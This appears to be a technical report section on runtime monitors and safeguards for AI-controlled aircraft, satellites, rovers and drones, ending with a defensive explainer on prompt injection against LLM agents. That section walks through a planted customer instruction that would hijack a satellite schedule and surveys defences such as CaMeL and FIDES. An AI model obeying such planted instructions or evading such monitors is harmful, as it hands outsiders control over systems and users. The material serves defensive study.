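Both ran in what AFRL calls "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded but gave them no control. This is a sensible way to test a new monitor, since a false alarm can't disturb the flight. But the monitors weren't protecting the satellite, and the announcement doesn't explain what was. It also includes no pointing-error measurements, so the flight is harder to assess than LeLaR's, for which the researchers published them.

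### Behind an aircraft's flight controls

A fighter jet can't switch off its controls and tumble while it waits for help, so the US Air Force has kept human pilots aboard its AI test aircraft and left much of the existing protection in place.

The best-known of these aircraft is the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades to test different flight controls. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the Air Force and DARPA installed AI on it in late 2022, and the aircraft flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023.

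The AI can make the aircraft pitch, roll and turn hard. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a monitor on a human pilot in the same aircraft. It describes a module that gives outside software the aircraft's state and translates the software's commands for the actuators, which move the control surfaces.

Automatic "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. Gray rated every AI flight test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16.

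The X-62A's safety trips are probably the most convincing safeguard on any of these vehicles. Engineers proved them in the late 1990s, long before the AI arrived, and left them unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft's computers. The trips limit the aircraft's motion, so the limits are the same whether the experimental controller is a neural network or an engineer's rule. The flight-test company Calspan describes the X-62A's unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection in AI tests.

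The safety pilot can also disconnect the AI. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that the AI stayed within every limit, since an automatic trip could have acted before the pilot needed to.

A pilot's switch is a weak safeguard when there is little time to react. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers half a kilometre in two seconds, which may be too far if the ground or another aircraft is close. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined this danger in a hypothetical test where a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. One monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The X-62A's safety trips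 would be a second monitor and leave the safety pilot some room to recover.

The Air Force has since given the AI harder tasks. In February, The Aviationist (2026) reported on missile-evasion software for the X-62A, again with test pilots ready to disengage it. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes an AI agent using live infrared sensor data in April to direct the jet towards another aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Live sensor data makes the test more realistic, but a misleading reading could now steer the aircraft.

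### AI on a standard F-16

The X-62A is one of a kind. The VENOM programme, run by the Air Force and DARPA, is adapting six ordinary F-16s so that more AI systems can fly. According to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the modified jets first flew in June, and the first AI-controlled flight followed in July.

DARPA (2026) reports that engineers automated the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) adds that the AI can set the engine's thrust through a new automatic throttle, while the jet's flight control computer still handles the control surfaces. So the AI presumably requests a manoeuvre, much as a pilot does by moving the stick, and the flight control computer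 works out how to move each surface.

This resembles Edge Node Lite, where the payload requests an attitude and another computer commands the wheels. Unlike that system, an aircraft can get into danger within seconds even when every request has the right form. VENOM's hardware is therefore meant to keep the AI within the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads that the aircraft can safely handle. Pilots can also start and stop particular algorithms during flight.

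There is little published evidence yet on how well these protections work. The July announcements from DARPA and AFRL don't report how often pilots took control or any test in which the hardware stopped a dangerous command. They do show that engineers can add AI control to an existing aircraft without rewriting the software that keeps it stable.

### On the ground, before the commands leave

NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars in December 2025 along routes planned by Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, led the work. The model ran on Earth and had no control over the transmitter.

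A rover driver normally studies images and slope data, then marks a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint the rover starts a new set of instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a route, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

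The engineers next ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands would work with the rover's flight software. The simulation also predicted the rover's position and any hazards along the route.

People also reviewed the route and made a few small changes. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic says they did this because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly. JPL, however, writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is more specific and probably more accurate.

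The correction mattered because loose sand can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. A simulation can only predict hazards that its map contains, so a reviewer with different pictures may notice hazards that both the planner and the simulator missed.

After the checks, the engineers sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The rover's own navigation system, AutoNav, can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the approved plan didn't control every movement of the wheels.

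Careful review was possible partly because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live and operators already had to prepare each drive in advance. A parked rover can also wait while people study the next plan. LeLaR, by contrast, issues new wheel commands every second, too quickly for a person to approve each one.

JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time needed to plan a route. They could use the time saved for more drives, but they would then have more plans to review. Two successful drives don't show how well reviewers would catch errors if errors were so rare that the reviewers stopped expecting them.

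### Comparing the vehicles

Among the vehicles in this table, the learned part with the most direct control of motors flew on a four-kilogram satellite that can tumble without harm. The learned part on Perseverance, which would be far harder to replace, had the least authority. The table's evidence comes from ordinary tests and operations, not from attacks like those on Little Bird.

| Vehicle | Where the learned part runs | What it may command | What can overrule it | Evidence so far |
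|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Node Lite's satellite | Payload computer | Any attitude, by request to the attitude control board | Flight processor cuts the payload's power; safe mode | Seven tracking runs, the last two stable |
| InnoCube | Attitude control processor | Turning force of three wheels, within limits | Safety Cage in the same software; 15-minute limit | Within one degree on all 13 turns in two December tests; the cage never intervened |
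| AFRL's small satellite | On board, on an unnamed computer | The satellite's orientation | Monitors had no control; AFRL describes no other override | One announced flight, without published measurements |
| X-62A | Added computers behind the safety trips | Pitch, roll and hard turns | Automatic trips on more than 200 limits; safety pilot | Mock dogfights in 2023; 27 intercepts in 2026 |
| VENOM F-16s | Added equipment connected to the existing flight controls | Thrust, and manoeuvres through the flight control computer | Pilot's switch; hardware meant to enforce the flight envelope | AI-controlled flights since July 2026, with few published results |
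| Perseverance | On Earth | Nothing directly; it proposes a route | Simulation and human review before sending; AutoNav during the drive | Two drives, 456 metres in total |

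## Can a simple monitor bound a controller that nobody can verify?

The neural network that steers InnoCube has about 11,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody has proved how it will respond to every combination of sensor readings. InnoCube's Safety Cage doesn't need such a proof, because it only compares wheel commands and sensor readings with fixed limits. The Safety Cage is a version of an older idea called the Simplex architecture. Under the right conditions, this architecture gives a guarantee about the vehicle that doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

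### Two controllers and a switch

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes Simplex, a design that combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, a simple, verified backup, and a switch that chooses between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), the result keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. The system runs the fast program but only lets it rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list.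 The answer is always correct however the first sort is done, even if a person does it by hand.

Vehicles are harder because nobody can tell from a single wheel command whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup could still cope with the resulting state and, if so, let the command through.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight control software is complex and was new for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses simpler rules from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

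*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the controller it replaces. For example, a rover's network might navigate through a building, while the backup only brakes.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a rover is heading for a wall at 3 metres per second, and its backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared:

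stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking) = 9 / 4 = 2.25 metres

One metre from the wall, the rover hasn't hit anything, but switching controllers can no longer prevent a collision. At this speed, the recoverable set contains only positions more than 2.25 metres from the wall.

The switch must act before the rover leaves that set, because sensing and reacting take time. If the sensor reports every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, the rover can travel 0.6 metres before it starts to slow down. The switch must therefore act at 2.85 metres, or earlier if the network could accelerate the rover during the delay.

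The guarantee can be proved one step at a time. The vehicle starts in the recoverable set, and the switch allows a command only if the vehicle will still be in the set when the backup could next take over. Otherwise the backup takes over now, while it can still keep the vehicle safe. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chose its command.

Engineers can rarely calculate the exact set for a complicated vehicle, so they look for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. This is safe, but the backup then interrupts the better controller more often than necessary.

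ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes such an architecture for uncrewed aircraft. It distinguishes the bounds that the vehicle must never cross (the wall in the rover example) from the threshold at which the monitor acts (the 2.85-metre mark). A person may serve as the backup, as the X-62A's safety pilot does. For spacecraft, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidelines for using learned models inside a "safety cage", and InnoCube's engineers followed its proposal. Developers still have to work out the limits for their own vehicle.

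### How far ahead the monitor must look

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a guarantee holds on a real wheeled robot. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as a parcel robot on a pavement might. The backup was a simple path-following rule, and a laptop needed about 100 minutes to calculate the recoverable set for each version of it. Twenty times a second, the monitor predicted the state that the main controller's command would put the robot in, and switched to the backup if that state was outside the set.

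To imitate a fault, the team reversed the main controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough. Over 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The real robot needed much more warning:

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 seconds | 11.44 metres |
| 5 | 0.25 seconds | 2.31 metres |
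| 10 | 0.5 seconds | 1.11 metres |
| 15 | 0.75 seconds | 0.68 metres |

The proof used equations that omitted effects such as wheel slip and the motors' delay. The team found a sufficient margin by trial, so the real robot's safety depends more on tests than on the proof. An attacker who controlled the network could also look for situations where the equations are least accurate, which a simple steering fault doesn't do.

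The team then had the monitor, now looking 12 steps ahead, supervise a neural network that had learned by imitating a human driver. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The backup took control three times, for about a second at most, not counting false alarms at the start and end of the track. The monitor's calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 available.

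### How fast could the network spin InnoCube?

Part of the Safety Cage's protection needs no prediction. The cage limits the speed of each reaction wheel, and a wheel can't give the satellite more angular momentum than it stores. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest and nothing outside pushes on them:

body's turning rate = wheel's inertia × wheel's speed / body's inertia

Djebko and colleagues give the wheel's inertia as 0.0000568 kilogram square metres. A wheel at 1,500 revolutions per minute turns 9,000 degrees a second, so the fastest rate about the X axis is 9,000 × 0.0000568 / 0.0428, or about 12 degrees a second.

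| Axis | Wheel speed limit (revolutions per minute) | Body's inertia (kg m²) | Fastest turn (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,500 | 0.0428 | 11.9 |
| Y | 1,500 | 0.0422 | 12.1 |
| Z | 700 | 0.00985 | 24.2 |

Under these assumptions, no output from the network can turn the satellite faster. If the wheels could reach their full rated momentum of 0.03 newton-metre-seconds, the satellite could spin at about 175 degrees a second about its long (Z) axis.

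The wheel limits keep rotation about the X and Y axes well below the cage's shutdown limit of 20 degrees a second, but not rotation about the Z axis, so the cage also needs its separate check of the body's rotation. For the network's first flight, the Z wheel was limited to 500 revolutions per minute, which allows 17.3 degrees a second, so the wheel limits alone would have been enough for a satellite starting at rest. The team later raised the Z wheel's limit to 700, which made the rotation check necessary for that axis.

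That check has its own delay because the control loop runs once a second. In that time the Z wheel's speed can change by 100 revolutions per minute, which changes the satellite's rotation by about 3.5 degrees a second. A satellite turning at 19.9 degrees a second could therefore reach 23.4 before the next check. To guarantee that it never passed 20, the cage would have to act at about 16.5. Briefly exceeding 20 is probably tolerable here, since the main dangers of fast rotation are strain on the flexible antennas, a weaker radio link and less effective use of sunlight.

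The assumptions behind the table don't always hold:

- **Starting at rest.** One test in December 2025 began with the satellite already turning at 6.2 degrees a second about the Z axis. If its wheels were stopped at that moment, the possible maximum was about 30.
- **No outside push.** In a magnetic field of 40 microteslas, a plausible value for that orbit, one of the satellite's magnetic torquers could add about 5 degrees a second about the Z axis in a minute.
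- **Accurate wheel speeds.** If a wheel ran 185 revolutions per minute faster than its sensor reported, an error as large as the false jump in orbit, the Z figure would rise to about 31.

The rotation check helps in all these cases because it measures the rotation directly, whatever caused it.

This bound still holds when the network changes, so operators can upload a new network, trained in a different way, without repeating the calculation. ASTM lists a similar benefit for aircraft, where developers could update the unverified part after certification with fewer changes to the approval. But the bound covers only how fast the satellite turns, so a network that stayed within it could still point a camera at the Sun.

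### What the monitor measures, and whether it is true

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the guarantee depends on a correct monitor, a safe backup and the conditions under which switching preserves safety. All of these depend on measurements.

The vehicle's sensors must detect the danger in time. Rotation and the distance to a wall are easy to measure. Loose sand on Mars is much harder to detect, because a rover's sensors may register soft ground only after its wheels have sunk in. Some tasks given to AI agents have no measurable limit.

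The monitor also needs accurate measurements. The software that pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72 was a kind of monitor, and a false angle reading triggered it. A monitor therefore adds a new way for the vehicle to fail. ASTM's architecture includes an "input manager", which checks whether separately measured values are consistent before the monitor uses them.

InnoCube's network and Safety Cage rely on the same gyroscope, so a gyroscope stuck at zero would give both false readings. Engineers corrected a smaller error of 0.76 degrees a second on one axis. That error would soon have ruined an attempt to point within one degree, but it would hardly have affected a check against the Safety Cage's limit of 20 degrees a second, so a monitor with a generous limit can use a much less accurate sensor than the controller needs.

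Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how a vehicle responds and stop the original Simplex design from working. If the rover's brakes lost half their strength, its stopping distance at 3 metres per second would double to 4.5 metres, and a switch set to act at 2.85 metres would act too late.

### Keeping the monitor out of the network's reach

Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part or stop it from running on time. InnoCube's cage runs as a module in the same software as its network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter separation on a small rover. The network and the monitor run in different virtual machines on one chip, under a hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware between them.

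The monitor's side reads a laser distance sensor and controls the motors. The network's side has a camera and an internet connection. It receives the distances through one memory buffer and sends back a speed and a turning rate through another. The network therefore can't falsify the monitor's measurements or command the motors directly.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, to drive along a corridor of about 20 metres. The monitor limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when it is closer, then stops it if it gets closer still. The team put the system through three difficult tests:

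- They replaced the network's output with a constant command of nearly 3 metres per second towards a wall. The rover stopped before hitting it.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor ordered a stop within its 0.1-second cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course.

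The attack used a speed setting that the team had built in for it, so it tested the speed limits more than the isolation. The team also chose the distances for each limit by experiment. These tests show the arrangement works in one corridor, but they don't prove the rover can never crash.

Nesti and colleagues used more theory on a second machine, a motorised arm that balances a rod upright. Its monitor checks every 2 milliseconds whether

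xᵀPx < 1

Here x is a list of two angles and how fast each is changing, and P is a table of weights. The engineers choose P so that the backup can recover from every state that passes the test. In one experiment, the network began to lose control after someone pushed the rod, and the backup took over. To prevent rapid switching, the network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1.

Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the rod out of the recoverable set before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left out the prediction because time and computing power were limited. They considered their estimate of the set cautious enough, and no failure occurred in their experiments. Given the delivery robot's 11-metre deviation, designers probably shouldn't leave out the prediction without testing that choice on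 their own vehicle.

### A safe state to switch to

InnoCube's fallback is easy, because the satellite can tumble with its wheels off and still gain power.

Even this can go wrong if a wheel has already built up momentum. Suppose the satellite is pointing steadily, and its Z wheel has reached 700 revolutions per minute by absorbing small pushes from outside. When the wheel loses power and slows to a stop, it returns its momentum to the body. By the same calculation as before, the satellite would end up turning at 24 degrees a second, faster than the cage allows. The 15-minute limit on experiments leaves less time for momentum to build up.

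An aircraft near the ground has no comparable fallback. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, and its backup can bend its path upwards with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity:

radius of the curve = speed² / acceleration = 40,000 / 40 = 1,000 metres

height lost = radius × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 290 metres

If the pull-up takes one second to begin, the jet loses another 140 metres of altitude, so the monitor must act at least 430 metres above the ground, and higher if the ground ahead is rising. Ground collision avoidance is one of ASTM's worked examples.

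This backup has to fly the aircraft well, and something still has to keep flying it after the pull-up. The monitor also has to allow deliberate low flying, because acting too early would interrupt a normal landing. InnoCube, by contrast, can keep tumbling until an operator intervenes, so an early shutdown loses only an experiment.

### A drone with both a partition and a monitor

The rebuilt Little Bird confined attackers to the camera partition, but it would have obeyed any authenticated order, however harmful. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) try to fix this weakness in ordinary drones. They assume an attacker controls both the ground station and the drone's network software.

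The design uses the seL4 kernel to keep the network software away from flight control, and a monitor called DATUM checks each command before the flight software receives it. The partition is needed because an attacker who had taken over the drone's operating system could otherwise bypass the monitor. But the partition alone would still let a harmful command in the correct format reach the flight software.

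The team considered three attacks that use only permitted commands:

- **Unsafe settings.** The autopilot PX4 accepts a maximum pitch rate (how fast the nose may rise or fall) of up to 1,800 degrees a second. Earlier research found that, with certain other settings, a drone crashed at 221, just above the default of 220.
- **A badly timed action.** An attacker opens the parachute while the drone is climbing.
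- **Leftover instructions.** An attacker uploads more waypoints than announced, and the drone may follow the extra ones on a later mission.

DATUM detected all three. The team also measured how long messages took to arrive in simulations of PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used autopilot:

| Configuration | ArduPilot (milliseconds) | PX4 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| With isolation | 3.8 | 6.7 |
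| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 | 6.9 |

The monitor itself added only about a quarter of a millisecond and 14 megabytes of memory. Isolation added much more overhead to PX4. The researchers attribute this mainly to how their software passes messages between partitions, which they think they could improve.

The security results are less conclusive. The researchers knew the three attacks in advance and sent the harmful messages directly to the monitor, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could bypass the monitor. They also didn't fly a physical drone.

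Good rules are also hard to write. The researchers' example formula caps the maximum pitch rate at the product of three other settings, each with an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the cap would be zero and the monitor would reject even PX4's normal value of 220. The command language these autopilots use has more than 300 commands, and many could need rules that depend on the drone's settings or what it is doing.

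DATUM also lacks Simplex's backup controller. When it blocks a bad command, it relies on the flight software to keep the drone flying safely. This usually makes sense if the drone is already flying steadily, but sometimes the blocked command would have helped. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute against the rules to slow the drone before a head-on crash.

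## Can an agent's instructions be separated from the data it reads?

A monitor such as DATUM checks a command that something else has already chosen. With an AI agent, an attacker can also influence that choice by writing text that the agent will read. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

Telephone networks once had the same weakness. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network's control signals travelled along the same path as callers' voices (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the problem ended only when a new system moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s.

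### One stream of tokens

Satellites already separate instructions from data. The receiver checks a telecommand's authentication code before any flight software acts on the command. Camera images never enter the command decoder, so an order written in a photographed scene cannot steer the example satellite.

A language model has no command decoder. The software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything the agent has read into one string, then splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model uses all these tokens together to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one and repeats. When the output has the form of a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the string.

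In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website built a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, the visitor could type a command and get the database to run it. The solution was to set the command's structure first and add the name afterwards, so that the database couldn't treat the name as an instruction. A language model has no stage at which it handles instructions and data differently, so the same solution isn't available.

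Schneier thinks somebody may eventually separate instructions from data, but also points out that mixing them is useful because people want a model to change what it does based on what it reads.

### A customer's message

Suppose the company that runs the example satellite authorizes an agent to send pointing requests, each with coordinates and a time. The operator tells the agent to read the day's messages from customers and schedule the pictures they want.

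One customer sends a message asking for a picture of a harbour on Tuesday. Further down, the message includes an instruction for the scheduling software to cancel all other bookings and photograph the harbour on every pass this week.

If the agent obeys, the control centre adds a correct authentication code to each command. Every coordinate is also within range, so the satellite accepts all the commands. The customer has then taken over the satellite's schedule without needing a password or a transmitter.

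The agent can't ignore every order it finds in a message, because the request for a picture on Tuesday is also an order from an outsider. It has to carry out the orders that the operator's instructions cover and ignore the rest. A human scheduler would do this easily, knowing that customers may book their own pictures but not cancel other people's, and a defence for the agent has to make the same distinction.

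David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with less authority than the model can trick it into using its own. Designers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In this example, the answer depends on whether those tools can send only pointing requests or any command in the database.

### Training the model to rank instructions

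One family of defences trains the model itself to separate instructions from data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares an ordinary language model to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, with access to everything. OpenAI trained models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict, so that the operator's order would outrank the customer's note.

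To separate instructions from data, a model needs some sign of where each piece of text came from. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes two existing methods. Developers can insert special tokens that mark where instructions and data begin, or add a learned set of numbers to each token's internal representation to indicate its priority. StruQ, a system summarised in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), combines ordinary software that sorts instructions and data into separate parts with a model trained to follow only the instructions.

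Software can reliably sort instructions from data. For example, it can strip the special markers from a customer's message so that no outsider can forge them. But nothing forces the model to follow the markers, because they are part of the same input as everything else and the model has only learned to respond to them. By contrast, hardware blocks every attempt by a program to write outside its partition.

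Training does reduce the risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that ranking doesn't eliminate it, and that researchers tested the method mainly on models alone, not on deployed agents. A small remaining failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model ignores 99 of every 100 planted orders, and an attacker sends 200. If the attempts are independent:

chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

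For comparison, two days of guessing at a telecommand's authentication code has a chance of about 3 in 10³².

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated most defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist planted instructions, but that defences outside the model have had few such tests.

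Agents in everyday use are still vulnerable. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome, within ten days. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. Neither report measures how often an attack on a typical user succeeds.

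Better training may help a model separate instructions from data more reliably, but researchers don't yet agree on what complete separation would mean. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open problem, including how to define it precisely and whether anyone could build a model that provably meets that definition at a reasonable cost.

### A planner that never reads the message

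The other kind of defence assumes that planted text may fool the model and puts the boundary in ordinary software. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this in 2025 with CaMeL ("Defeating Prompt Injections by Design"), which adds code that tracks where every value came from.

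Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together. On the example satellite, they would work like this:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the operator's order and the list of tools. It never sees a customer's message. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools.
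3. When the plan needs information from a message, the interpreter passes the message to a second language model, the quarantined reader. The reader has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as a pair of coordinates and a time.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from the answer inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

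The plan itself might be only three lines long:

```
for message in read_messages("today"):
    booking = ask_reader("Which place, and when?", message)
    request_picture(booking.place, booking.time)
```

The customer's note reaches only the reader. Even if the reader follows it completely, the answer has room for one place and one time, and the plan contains no line that cancels a booking. For any two messages m and m′:

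kinds of command the plan can issue after m = kinds of command it can issue after m′

Like the noninterference equation for partitions, this guarantee doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. It is narrower, though, because it covers which commands the plan can issue but not the values inside them. The component that reads the data could still return the wrong coordinates.

The tags and policies are meant to control the values. For example, a policy could allow a customer's coordinates only in that customer's booking, and only within the region the customer has paid for. The company has to write such rules because CaMeL can't determine what each customer is entitled to.

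### The price of a fixed plan

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that the agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. With CaMeL, it also used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The designers reported no successful injections of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop.

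They excluded attacks that change only what the agent writes, so a poisoned report can still produce a misleading summary, which may do harm if somebody acts on it. They also showed that an outsider can sometimes infer secrets from how a plan behaves, such as whether it stops with an error. These leaks are like the covert channels that researchers found in separation kernels.

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, and only when the plan reaches that call. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent working for a company's security team may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. If the plan leaves out the approval, the agent may work through a long analysis before the policy stops it at the last step.

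Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the first tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of states and possible transitions, and a program called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for violations of rules about the order of steps. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. Spacecraft engineers use a similar rule when they require an arming command before a hazardous one. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

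### Labels and locked boxes

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole plan before anyone reads a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner choose one step at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security method that labels every piece of data and restricts where it may go based on its label.

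FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted. A result that combines several pieces of data is only as trusted as the least trusted piece. Another label lists who may read the data, so that the agent can't forward a private email to a stranger.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still use the contents without reading them, for example by telling the software to send the text of variable 3 to the operator.

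Sometimes the planner needs to know what is inside before it can choose the next step. It can then ask a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the message asks for a picture. The size of that set limits how much influence the message can have:

influence in bits ≤ log₂(number of possible answers)

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight actions carries at most three. Free text has no useful limit on how much it can carry. A policy can allow commands based on a yes-or-no answer and still forbid commands based on free text. An attacker may cause a wrong answer but can't add an option that the planner didn't offer.

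Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without rules, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions. With the rules enforced, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any that broke them. The difference was in how much useful work each could still do when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
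|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The ordinary agent loses so much because one untrusted email in its context blocks most later actions. FIDES keeps the email out of the context, so the agent can still take more actions. Travel is the exception, because many travel tools are allowed to work with untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Current models would probably complete more.

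Better models can't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. In more than 40 per cent of the banking and messaging tasks, the next step depended on what the agent had read, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

The perfect security score also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but nobody who deploys a real agent has a list of the data that attacks will use. In one banking task, the user had asked the agent to change the password if it saw a suspicious payment. The agent changed it because a payment was large, and payment amounts counted as trusted data. Whoever makes a payment chooses the amount, so in a real bank an outsider might be able to trigger the change. Narisetty and colleagues add that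 none of the designs they surveyed specifies in enough detail how to assign labels. If an operator pastes a customer's message into an order, for instance, any note planted in the message becomes trusted.

### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designers that needs no interpreter or labels. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

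- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise, for example by approving each action. The satellite agent has all three, because it reads customers' messages, uses the control centre's systems and sends commands. The company could let the agent read only messages from company staff, connect it only to a simulator, or have it draft pointing requests for the operator to approve.

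Meta's examples include a travel assistant that asks before it books anything and a programming agent that reads only material from approved authors. An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

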